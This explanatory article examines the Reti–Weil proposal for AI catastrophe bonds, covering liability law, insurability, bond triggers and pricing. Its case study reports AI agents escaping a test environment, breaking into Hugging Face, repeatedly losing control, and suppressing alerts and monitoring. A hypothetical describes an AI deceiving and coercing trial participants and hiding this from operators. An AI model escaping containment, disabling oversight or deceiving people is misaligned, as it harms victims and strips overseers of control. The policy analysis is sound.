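# Catastrophe bonds for extreme AI risk: the Reti–Weil proposal and AI liability

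## What gap in AI liability is the proposal meant to fill?

A catastrophe bond, or cat bond, pays investors a high return, but they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers already use these bonds to pass on part of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose the same instrument for disasters that AI might cause in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems would pay for the protection. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has written since 2024 about the weakness in liability law that the bonds address. A company that causes harm can pay only what it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against harm far beyond its means. Insurance often helps with losses too large for a single company, but insurers do not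 currently sell liability cover for extreme AI catastrophes.

### How liability law treats AI harm

Tort law lets people sue over civil wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car accidents, medical malpractice and dangerous products. A plaintiff who wins usually receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for the injury. The prospect of paying damages also changes how people behave before any harm occurs. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, because the people who profit from an activity do not bear its full cost. Liability shifts that cost back to them.

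Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that lawsuits are a better fit for AI risk than a tax. He expects that victims of an AI accident will often be able to identify the system that hurt them, while nobody can easily measure how much risk a developer's decisions add. Climate change is the opposite case, because governments can measure and tax a ton of carbon dioxide, but hardly anyone could trace a particular flood to a particular emitter.

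Under US law, plaintiffs usually seek damages for negligence, which requires them to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that such care would have prevented the injury. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this inquiry is narrow. After a car hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests before releasing a system, but not whether the developer should have released it at all. A developer that followed common practice could therefore escape liability even if that practice was inadequate. Product liability offers plaintiffs little more, since in most AI cases they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

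Strict liability means legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness. US courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to put the training and deployment of advanced AI systems in the same category. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he called this a fairly modest request because the legal doctrine already exists and courts would only be recognizing a new instance of it. He also thought courts were unlikely to do so until someone persuades them that AI is dangerous. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it raises their own cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

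Even under a perfect strict liability rule, a developer may be unable to pay the damages a court could award. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion from its assets and insurance, and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it goes bankrupt at $100 billion and the victims bear the rest. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million a year of expected harm, more than it costs. But it would save the developer only $50 million a year, so a developer that looks only at its own finances would turn it down.

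The limit on insurance coverage may be quite low compared with the harms people worry about. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the largest available policies at around $10 billion. His interviewer noted that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh regulations, so $10 billion would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Some catastrophes would also make lawsuits impossible, since human extinction would leave nobody to sue and a lesser catastrophe could leave no working courts. Weil calls all of these risks uninsurable, including those that are simply too large to cover.

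Weil argues that although AI executives don't want to die either, their private stake in avoiding catastrophe is far too small. A company can see a 50% chance of making $100 billion as worth a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, even when that bet is terrible for everyone else.

### Why insurers avoid extreme AI harm

With liability insurance, a company pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays damages on its behalf up to an agreed limit. Insurers in turn buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies, so that one very bad year does not ruin them. Insurers can make their customers safer by inspecting them, setting conditions or charging the riskier ones more. But a company that no longer pays for its own accidents also has less reason to prevent them, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance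 reduces harm overall only where the insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. (Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.)

Insurance depends on pooling risks. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who each face a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, or $100 million, and will see more than twenty less than once every 500 years on average. Premiums and a moderate reserve are enough to cover them. But suppose all 1,000 customers run the same AI model, and a single flaw in it causes all their losses at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need $10 billion on hand to pay the claims.

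Insurers worry that AI could cause losses for many policyholders at once, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Thousands of unrelated businesses now rely on the same few models. Reinsurers cannot fix the problem, because they too survive by spreading unrelated losses.

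Reti and Weil identify two further obstacles to insurance, which are most serious for extreme harm. Insurers need a stable record of past losses to set a price, and a new, fast-changing technology has none. An AI catastrophe could also cost more than the entire capital of any single insurer and strain the reinsurance industry.

Insurers' standard checklist for judging whether private insurance can cover a risk comes from Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, who set out nine criteria in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst one could be, how large the average one is, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two ask whether adequate premiums and acceptable coverage limits are possible, and the last two ask whether the insurance fits public policy and the law. In *Gen AI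 Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI. They found the worst problems in the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between customer and insurer.

Insurers have little data for estimating the average loss. The losses and claims on a CSIS list range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's mistake, to $1.5 billion, for a copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. The list also includes a $25 million fraud that used faked video of a firm's executives and a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI Overviews feature. The lack of information matters because the customers with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy cover, and insurers cannot easily identify them.

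The Geneva Association calls these ratings subjective, and they mostly concern everyday business risks such as false outputs and copyright claims. Extreme harm would rate worse on the same list. The association expects losses from ordinary generative AI to happen often enough in the medium term for insurers to learn from them, but insurers can't count on that with catastrophes.

Most business policies predate generative AI and cover it by default, but insurers are now moving to remove that cover. CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurance groups filed for such exclusions in 2026. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, wording so broad that a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff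 mentioned AI. Some of these filings are precautionary. AIG obtained the right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to use that right. A few specialist insurers do sell AI policies, with limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Developers instead face a shortage of capacity, the amount of capital that insurers will commit to a risk. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks as of October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds. If developers cannot fully insure against copyright suits, they are far from being able to insure against a trillion-dollar disaster.

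Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law quoted by CSIS, argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a dedicated market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature as insurers gathered loss data from large breaches, and that is a poor model for risks where the first big loss could be the catastrophe itself. CSIS has a stake in the question because its funder, Fathom, promotes the independent safety verifiers that the CSIS study recommends.

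### Weil's plan for uninsurable risks

Weil set out his answer in January 2024 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024). It combines strict liability with compulsory liability insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. He has kept to the plan since, and a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave in February lists the same three parts.

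The insurance requirement would grow with a system's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount at a price the developer can afford. This gives a more cautious party a say in the decision, which matters if a company's leaders do not take the risk seriously. Weil made the case for mandatory insurance again in July 2026, in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, but he does not see it as a substitute for liability. A company that does not expect to pay for harm has little to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that insurance likely will not work without liability.

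The most unusual part is the use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would use them to "pull forward" liability for catastrophes that no court could deal with afterwards. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that suggested the harm could have been much worse, the developer would pay for that harm and for the larger risk it took.

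In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

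Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's award:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that no lawsuit could compensate in practice.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the same conduct that lawsuits could compensate.
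- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose training and deploying a system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Counting 8 billion lives at an assumed $10 million each, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that gives N = $80 billion. (Including future generations would make N far larger.) A plaintiff who suffered a tenth of the compensable harm, with average elasticity, would receive $80 billion × 0.1 × 1 = $8 billion. At twice the average elasticity, the award would be $16 billion.

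Such sums are meant to give developers the right incentives, though they look absurd as compensation. Unless a developer eliminates compensable harm entirely, it can reduce its expected punitive damages only by lowering N. If it prevents small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, it will save only on compensation. The elasticity terms also direct the largest awards towards accidents whose prevention would have made a catastrophe less likely.

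CT in the formula is an expected value, so it has to allow for the chance that no compensable accident ever happens. If the system above had only a 1 in 10 chance of causing one, the punitive damages after an accident would have to total $800 billion for the developer to face an expected bill of $80 billion. Weil suggests elsewhere in the same post that juries could base CT on the harm the system actually did. That would be much easier, but it would reduce the total to $80 billion and the expected bill to $8 billion, a tenth of the risk.

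### Objections to the plan

Juries would have to estimate N, and experts disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. Weil suggests juries could use tests of the system by specialist evaluators. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate how likely the system is to be capable of taking it, and another would estimate how likely the system would be to take it if it could. The estimate of N should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. Weil also argues that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury at least gets to see how a particular system failed. He thinks juries need not be precise, as long as their errors do not lean in one direction.

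Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. He would instead have the government charge developers a fee based on surveys of experts. The judgment-proof problem makes the variation more serious, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Bankruptcy limits the payment when a jury's estimate is far too high, but nothing makes up the shortfall when the estimate is far too low. Developers could therefore pay too little on average even if the juries' errors averaged out.

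Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They currently require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer, and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed compensatory damages. In the clinical trial example, they are 200 times as large as compensatory damages. Weil answers that the malice requirement makes little sense if the aim is to deter harm, and that state courts have the power to drop it. But he said on the AXRP podcast not to count on courts doing so, noting that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, scholars more prominent than he is, had made a similar case for reforming punitive damages and courts had not followed it. He puts more hope in legislatures, which could also announce the new rules before the first accident.

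The plan also depends on warning shots, the smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Weil accepts that if developers consider these unlikely, the threat of punitive damages will not restrain them. He says the plan could work without any such accidents happening, as long as developers expect them. Punitive damages can account for harms up to the largest insurable amount multiplied by the number of warning shots expected for each catastrophe. If that amount is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe and $100 billion with ten. Extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would require 8 million. At a lower ratio, punitive damages could still make developers more careful, but they would not cover the whole risk.

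A system that hides its aims until it can act on them successfully may give no warning. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil doubts that either possibility is likely, but says that good evidence for them would justify other measures, such as requiring government approval before a system is released.

Compulsory insurance would help because developers would start paying for the risk when they deploy a system, whether or not an accident follows. But if the required cover matched the worst harm a frontier system could do, it would far exceed what insurers offer today. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 plan for insuring AI agents, concludes that catastrophic AI risks will need purpose-built instruments. Its candidates include a mutual insurer owned by the developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds,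 which would raise the money from investors instead of insurers.

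## How would an AI catastrophe bond work?

Reti and Weil published their proposal on January 28, 2026, as a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a website for essays on AI policy. Weil's background is in tort law and Reti's is in finance. According to his AI Frontiers biography, Reti worked on credit risk at Bank of America before co-founding Exona Lab, a startup that measures exposure to AI risk. The BlueDot Impact podcast episode *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?*, in which Reti and his co-founder discussed the company, presents it as helping insurers price AI risks. Reti therefore has a commercial interest in the idea, since a market in AI cat bonds would need this kind of measurement.

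### An ordinary catastrophe bond

The first catastrophe bonds appeared in the mid-1990s, after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and left insurers unable to buy enough reinsurance. Insurers and reinsurers still sponsor most of them, but other organizations can too. *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) gives the example of New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which had trouble finding insurance after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The next year it sponsored a $200 million bond that would pay out if water rose above a set height at certain tidal gauges.

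The sponsor sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity authorized to act as an insurer. Investors can't sell insurance themselves without a license, so they buy a bond from the SPV, which insures the sponsor. The SPV holds their money in a trust account as collateral, in very safe assets such as US Treasury bills. The sponsor pays a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium, and the SPV passes this on to the investors along with the interest on the collateral. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, some or all of the collateral goes to the sponsor and the investors lose that money. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends, typically after about three years.

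A cat bond's full payout is held as collateral from the first day, so the money is there even after a disaster that could bankrupt an insurer. But the bond can never pay more than the collateral, and *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) explains that it normally pays only once. Traditional reinsurance often restores the cover after a claim, whereas a sponsor that has used up its cat bond has to find new investors.

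### The AI version

In the AI Frontiers proposal, the sponsor is an AI developer and the bond covers disasters that AI causes. Suppose a developer sponsors a three-year bond with $100 million of collateral and a 12% coupon, which is within the range Reti and Weil expect. The developer pays $12 million a year. If no disaster triggers the bond, the investors get their $100 million back after three years, plus $36 million in coupons and the interest on the collateral. If a disaster triggers the bond at the end of the second year, they have earned only $24 million plus interest, and they lose up to $100 million. The developer's other insurance and its own assets cover any harm above $100 million, and the victims bear whatever remains.

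Reti and Weil say the collateral would "fund payouts", but they don't specify whether the money would go to the developer or straight to the victims. This could matter a great deal, because a developer facing enormous claims after a catastrophe may well be bankrupt. If the money went to the developer without restrictions, its lenders and suppliers could compete with the victims for it.

The likely buyers are hedge funds, specialist funds that invest in insurance-linked securities, and other large institutions. Most cat bonds are open only to professional investors. In the US, sponsors usually sell them under a rule that waives the disclosures required for a public sale but limits trading to institutions with at least $100 million in assets. Specialist funds held almost three-quarters of the cat bond market in 2020, largely on behalf of pension funds and similar investors.

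Developers might sponsor the bonds voluntarily. Reti and Weil point out that several already face lawsuits over their chatbots' alleged role in mental illness and deaths, and may want protection before courts have settled what they owe. But a developer has little reason to buy cover for damages far larger than it could pay. Regulators could instead require developers to carry a minimum amount of cover to hold a license, as they do with liability cover for nuclear plants and offshore drilling.

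### Three possible triggers

According to *Catastrophe Bond Triggers*, a guide from the cat bond news service Artemis, objective data must show beyond dispute whether the trigger event happened. Sponsors also worry about basis risk, the risk that they suffer a loss but the bond doesn't pay. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger for AI: court-awarded damages, a measurable event, and industry-wide losses.

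A trigger based on court-awarded damages would follow the developer's legal liability most closely. It resembles the indemnity trigger of an ordinary cat bond, which pays according to the sponsor's actual losses. The best precedent is a $200 million bond that the California utility PG&E sponsored in August 2018. It covered PG&E's liability for damage to other people's property from wildfires started by its equipment. According to Artemis' deal directory entry, *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)*, this was the first cat bond to cover a company's liability to third parties. The Camp Fire broke out three months later. In May 2019 state investigators named PG&E's power lines as the cause, and the market expected investors to lose their entire investment.

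PG&E's case took six months to reach that point, and it depended on a finding by fire investigators. A contested lawsuit over an AI disaster could take many years. Victims would have to wait, and the SPV would need the right to keep the collateral long after the bond was due to end. The bond also wouldn't pay if the court found no negligence, however severe the accident was.

The court trigger would give investors good reason to study a developer's safety, because they would lose money only through that developer's own liability. It would also create the usual moral hazard of insurance. Braun and Kousky warn that an insurer may become careless about the policies it sells and the claims it pays once a bond covers its losses. If settlements counted towards the trigger, an AI developer could likewise settle too generously, because investors would be paying. If only court awards counted, the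 developer would have a reason to refuse a fair settlement and go to trial.

Reti and Weil's second option is a parametric trigger, which pays when a measurement crosses a threshold. Their example is an AI system that gains access on its own to more than a certain amount of resources. This trigger doesn't require a court decision, so the money could arrive within days. But the measurement may not match the harm. Such mismatches happen even with hurricanes, which scientists have measured for decades.

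Jamaica had a $150 million cat bond in place when Hurricane Beryl hit the island in July 2024. The contract divided Jamaica and the sea around it into 19 areas and set an air pressure threshold for each, because a storm is stronger when the pressure at its center is lower. The smallest possible payout was 30%, or $45 million. Beryl crossed six of the areas (Insurance Journal, 2024), but its pressure was not low enough in any of them to trigger a payout. A Moody's researcher quoted in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) said that it missed by one or two millibars. Jamaica received nothing from the bond, though the storm cost it about 1.9% of GDP, according to a figure from its planning institute in the Jamaica Stock Exchange's *Survey Says Economy Remained on Course In 2024 Despite Significant Setbacks*.

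In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa, a far more destructive storm, crossed the same grid. This time the bond paid the full $150 million, according to the World Bank (2025), which had arranged it. An independent firm confirmed the payout nine days after landfall. The payout covered less than 2% of the physical damage, which the World Bank (2025) estimated in a second release at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's GDP.

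The World Bank told critics of the Beryl result that cat bonds are for the rarest disasters, and that a trigger that is easier to meet costs more. Jamaica had other funds for smaller storms, and its government evidently still thinks cat bonds are worthwhile. It bought $200 million of cover through a new one in May 2026, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

AI has no equivalent of air pressure, a single number that independent observers publish and that closely tracks how destructive a storm is. Developers also have far more influence over their systems than Jamaica has over the weather. A developer could concentrate on preventing or concealing whatever the contract measured, while neglecting other dangers. If the payout went to the developer regardless of its losses, it could profit from a failure that hurt nobody.

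An index trigger would release the collateral when AI-related losses across the whole industry passed a certain total. Insurers already use such triggers for natural disasters. An independent firm collects their loss reports and adds them up, which takes time but prevents any one sponsor from influencing the result. For AI, this would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame, but Reti and Weil acknowledge that it would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

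Suppose five developers each have a 0.4% chance a year of causing a disaster large enough to trigger the index, for a total of about 2%. If one of them halves its own risk, the total falls only to 1.8%. The expected loss on its bond would then fall by a tenth, compared with half if the trigger were tied to that developer alone. Reti and Weil's proposed safety score, the Catastrophic Risk Index, could restore some of the lost incentive to reduce risk if riskier developers had to pay a higher coupon.

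Reti and Weil think the most practical early design might combine a measurable event with a court decision. If monitors detected a specified technical failure, the money would go into escrow, where neither side could withdraw it. Victims would receive it only after a court confirmed that the developer was liable. Since the SPV already holds the collateral, the main benefit of escrow is that investors can't take their money back while the case is in court. The bond would pay only if both conditions were met, so if the technical definition didn't cover a disaster, there might be no money left by the time the victims won in court.

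### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was serious but far from a catastrophe. To see how each trigger would have worked, suppose OpenAI had sponsored a $100 million bond beforehand.

With a court trigger, the investors would still have their money. California sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported. But the state is not mainly seeking damages. It wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Smalley (2026), in *California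 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It would take 40,000 violations to reach $100 million in penalties, and a bond that covered only damages wouldn't pay for penalties anyway. (OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.)

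A parametric trigger could also have paid out when it shouldn't have. If the contract had counted any unauthorized entry by an AI system into another company's servers, investors could have lost $100 million over an incident that did far less harm than that. A trigger that counted every loss of control would have been even worse. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The contract would therefore need some measure of severity, which would lead to the disputes that parametric triggers are supposed to avoid.

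Someone would also have to notice the event. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI did not realize what had happened until well afterwards, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An attack on a less alert victim might have gone unrecorded for much longer. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Unlike a hurricane, an AI system might be able to tamper with the records that determine whether a bond pays.

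Outsiders can check such records if the developer lets them in. The researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, about five weeks after the company announced the incident. OpenAI could redact parts of the report, but the researchers say that, apart from the marked redactions, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Investors with $100 million at stake would probably insist on stronger rights of access in the contract.

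An index trigger would almost certainly have stayed below its threshold, which is the right result for a bond meant only for catastrophes. Under the escrow design, the money might have been frozen since July. If California won, a court would have found that OpenAI broke the law but might not have awarded damages to anyone, so the contract would have to specify whether such a ruling counts as liability. Until the case was decided, the same $100 million might not be available for a second, worse incident, even though the first had shown that OpenAI needed the cover.

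### Who or what caused the disaster?

Attribution was easy in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. Commenters on the AI Frontiers newsletter version of the article raised harder cases. One asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, if a person helped it willingly, if systems from several developers acted together, or if an AI system helped someone obtain a biological weapon and that person used it.

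A court trigger would leave these questions to judges, who have long experience of dividing blame among several wrongdoers. With a parametric trigger, whoever drafts the contract would have to answer them in advance. They could exclude disasters that someone caused deliberately, but this would remove the biological weapon case, one of the harms people fear most from AI. With an index, nobody would need to identify the developer, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI caused. For example, if criminals used AI to write part of the code for an attack they could have carried out without it, somebody would have to decide whether to count the whole loss.

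Cyber catastrophe bonds already have a version of this problem. Insurers had sold about $800 million of them by late 2024, and Pain found that the contracts differed in which events and damages they covered and in how they excluded war and attacks on critical infrastructure. An AI bond that copied a broad infrastructure exclusion might not cover one of the disasters Reti and Weil use to motivate their proposal, an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages the power grid.

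Another reader objected that the worst disasters would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". No choice of trigger can solve this, because even a parametric bond needs somebody to confirm the event, a working bank to transfer the money, and Treasury bills that are still worth something. The bonds could help with disasters on that scale only by making them less likely.

### Letting developers write the trigger

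In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a similar bond, but for the failures of present-day AI instead of extreme disasters. Examples include a system that exploits a loophole in its instructions, and one that keeps giving confident but false answers where accuracy matters. They deliberately leave the trigger to each developer, which would choose the bad outcome its bond covers and define it before the sale. If that outcome occurred, the collateral would go directly to the victims.

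Papyshev and colleagues reject a standard list of triggers because AI systems fail in ways that even their makers don't foresee, so any list would soon be out of date. They also want each developer to define failure itself because it would then have to explain how it thinks its system could go wrong. Accredited auditors would assess the definition and the company's safety practices. Investors would use the auditors' ratings to decide what return to demand, and Papyshev and colleagues expect them to demand more if a trigger is too vague or too narrow.

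They are probably right about vague triggers, since investors dislike not knowing when they will lose their money. But narrow triggers are good for investors, who lose money only when the bond pays out. If one version of a bond has a 2% chance of paying out each year and a version with a narrower trigger has a 0.5% chance, investors should accept a lower coupon for the narrower one. The paper's own pricing model implies the same, because the required return falls as a payout becomes less likely. The World Bank made the same point about Jamaica's bond.

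A developer could therefore save money by choosing a trigger that almost never applies, and its investors would gladly agree. The people who might need the money have no say in the contract. Auditors could protect them by rating narrow triggers poorly, but only if the rating measured how well the bond protects victims. A rating of the risk to investors would make the narrowest triggers look safest.

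Custom triggers would also make prices hard to compare. If one developer pays a 6% coupon and another pays 12%, the first may be safer, or its bond may cover less. A regulator that made these bonds compulsory would need to set a minimum trigger, or developers could satisfy the rule with nearly worthless cover. It would then have to define AI failures in advance, which Papyshev and colleagues think no regulator can do well.

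## Can the risk be priced, and how much would the bonds cover?

Reti and Weil estimate that the first AI catastrophe bonds could provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover. The estimate depends heavily on their assumption that investors would lose an average of 2% of the collateral each year. They do not explain where the 2% comes from. If every payout used up the whole bond, a 2% average loss would mean a 1 in 50 chance of a triggering disaster each year.

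### From expected loss to cover

Cat bond investors expect to earn several times their average loss. In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil assume a risk multiple of 4 to 6 and add the expected loss on top. With an expected loss of 2% a year, the coupon is 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, or 10% to 14%. They suppose a frontier developer might pay about $10 million a year, since the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Five developers would together pay $50 million a year, enough to cover a 14% coupon on $357 million of bonds or a 10% coupon on $500 million.

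Reti and Weil draw on multiples published by Artemis, which calculates them differently. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) defines the multiple as the spread (the sponsor's yearly payment) divided by the expected loss, so the expected loss is already counted. By that definition, a 10% to 14% coupon is a multiple of 5 to 7. If Reti and Weil had applied their multiples of 4 to 6 this way, the coupon would be 8% to 12% and $50 million would support $417 million to $625 million, so their estimate is slightly cautious. The average multiple in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.29 by Artemis' definition, so an ordinary sponsor with a 2% expected loss might pay about 4.6%.

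The expected loss matters much more. In the table, the multiple stays at 5 to 7 (including the expected loss) and the total premium stays at $50 million a year.

| Expected loss | Coupon | Collateral supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5–3.5% | $1.4–2 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $143–200 million |

The real differences would probably be smaller, because Bodoff and Gan (2021) found that investors demand a higher multiple of the expected loss when that loss is smaller. At an expected loss of 0.5%, they might want ten times that, as they did for some of the lowest-risk bonds in early 2026. The coupon would then be 5%, and $50 million in coupons would support $1 billion of bonds.

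At a coupon of 10% to 14%, seven to ten years of premiums would equal the cover. A developer that saved $10 million a year instead would have $100 million plus interest after ten years, and would keep it if nothing went wrong. The bond would provide its full cover from the first day, but on average it would pay out $1 for every $5 to $7 in premiums. Companies accept such terms to protect themselves against ruin, but losing $100 million would not ruin a leading AI developer.

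### A model of the price

The proposal for AI risk bonds, in which each developer would write its own trigger, includes a simple model of the return investors would demand. An investor chooses between a safe asset and a bond that returns nothing if the AI system does enough harm to trigger it. Competition among investors pushes the bond's return to the point where the two choices are equally attractive:

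R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p × e^(ar))]

- R is what the investor gets back per dollar if the bond isn't triggered.
- r is what a dollar in the safe asset returns.
- a measures how much the investor dislikes risk.
- p is the investor's estimate of the probability of a payout. It depends on the average impact the investor expects the system to have, how widely the impact could vary, and how bad it must be to trigger the bond.

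Suppose the safe asset pays 4% interest (r = 1.04) and a = 2. If investors see a 2% chance of a payout, they will want an extra return of 7.7 cents on the dollar. At a 1% chance, they will want 3.7 cents.

In the model, a developer pays less if investors expect its system to do more good and less harm on average. It also pays less if the system is more predictable, provided that the expected outcome is better than the trigger. Greater predictability makes both very good and very bad outcomes less likely, and investors lose money only in the very bad ones.

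Both results depend on what investors believe, so a developer that only looks safer would also pay less. The model takes p as given and assumes that all investors agree on it. It leaves out other investments, so investors can't spread their risk or take into account any AI shares they own. It also assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, in which the likelihood of harm falls very quickly as the harm gets more extreme. This assumption may be badly wrong for catastrophes.

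### Pricing without a loss record

Sponsors of ordinary cat bonds usually hire a specialist modeling firm to estimate the expected loss, but the firm would have no past losses from AI catastrophes to work from. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a May 2026 paper, lists six criteria for insurability, one of which is that a loss's probability and severity can be assessed. If one expert puts the annual chance of a triggering disaster at 0.1% and another at 10%, their estimates of a fair price differ by a factor of 100.

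Weil replies that insurers can cover a risk without loss records, as they did with satellite launches before any satellite had failed under a policy and with nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and can charge more where the risk is ambiguous. A developer could then reduce its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate.

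These examples show that insurers will price a new risk, but not that the price will be accurate or that they will cover the worst losses. When insurers cover a satellite, most of what they can lose is the value of the satellite itself. For nuclear power, the US government also indemnified operators, and Trout notes that it set the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Operators could not lower this fee by running a plant more safely, so it gave them little reason to be careful.

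Cat bond investors have an easier task than insurers in one respect. They can't lose more than the collateral, so they need to know how likely the trigger is but not how far the harm might exceed the bond's limit. The charge for ambiguity could still deter developers. If a developer thinks its expected loss is 0.5%, a coupon of 10% to 14% is 20 to 28 times what it considers fair, so it would be unlikely to buy the cover voluntarily.

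Loss estimates could also come from hypothetical disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying the "data calls" of the US terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a malware attack on a large cloud provider. Most insurers in the program have had to take part in the data calls since 2017, and the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modeled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

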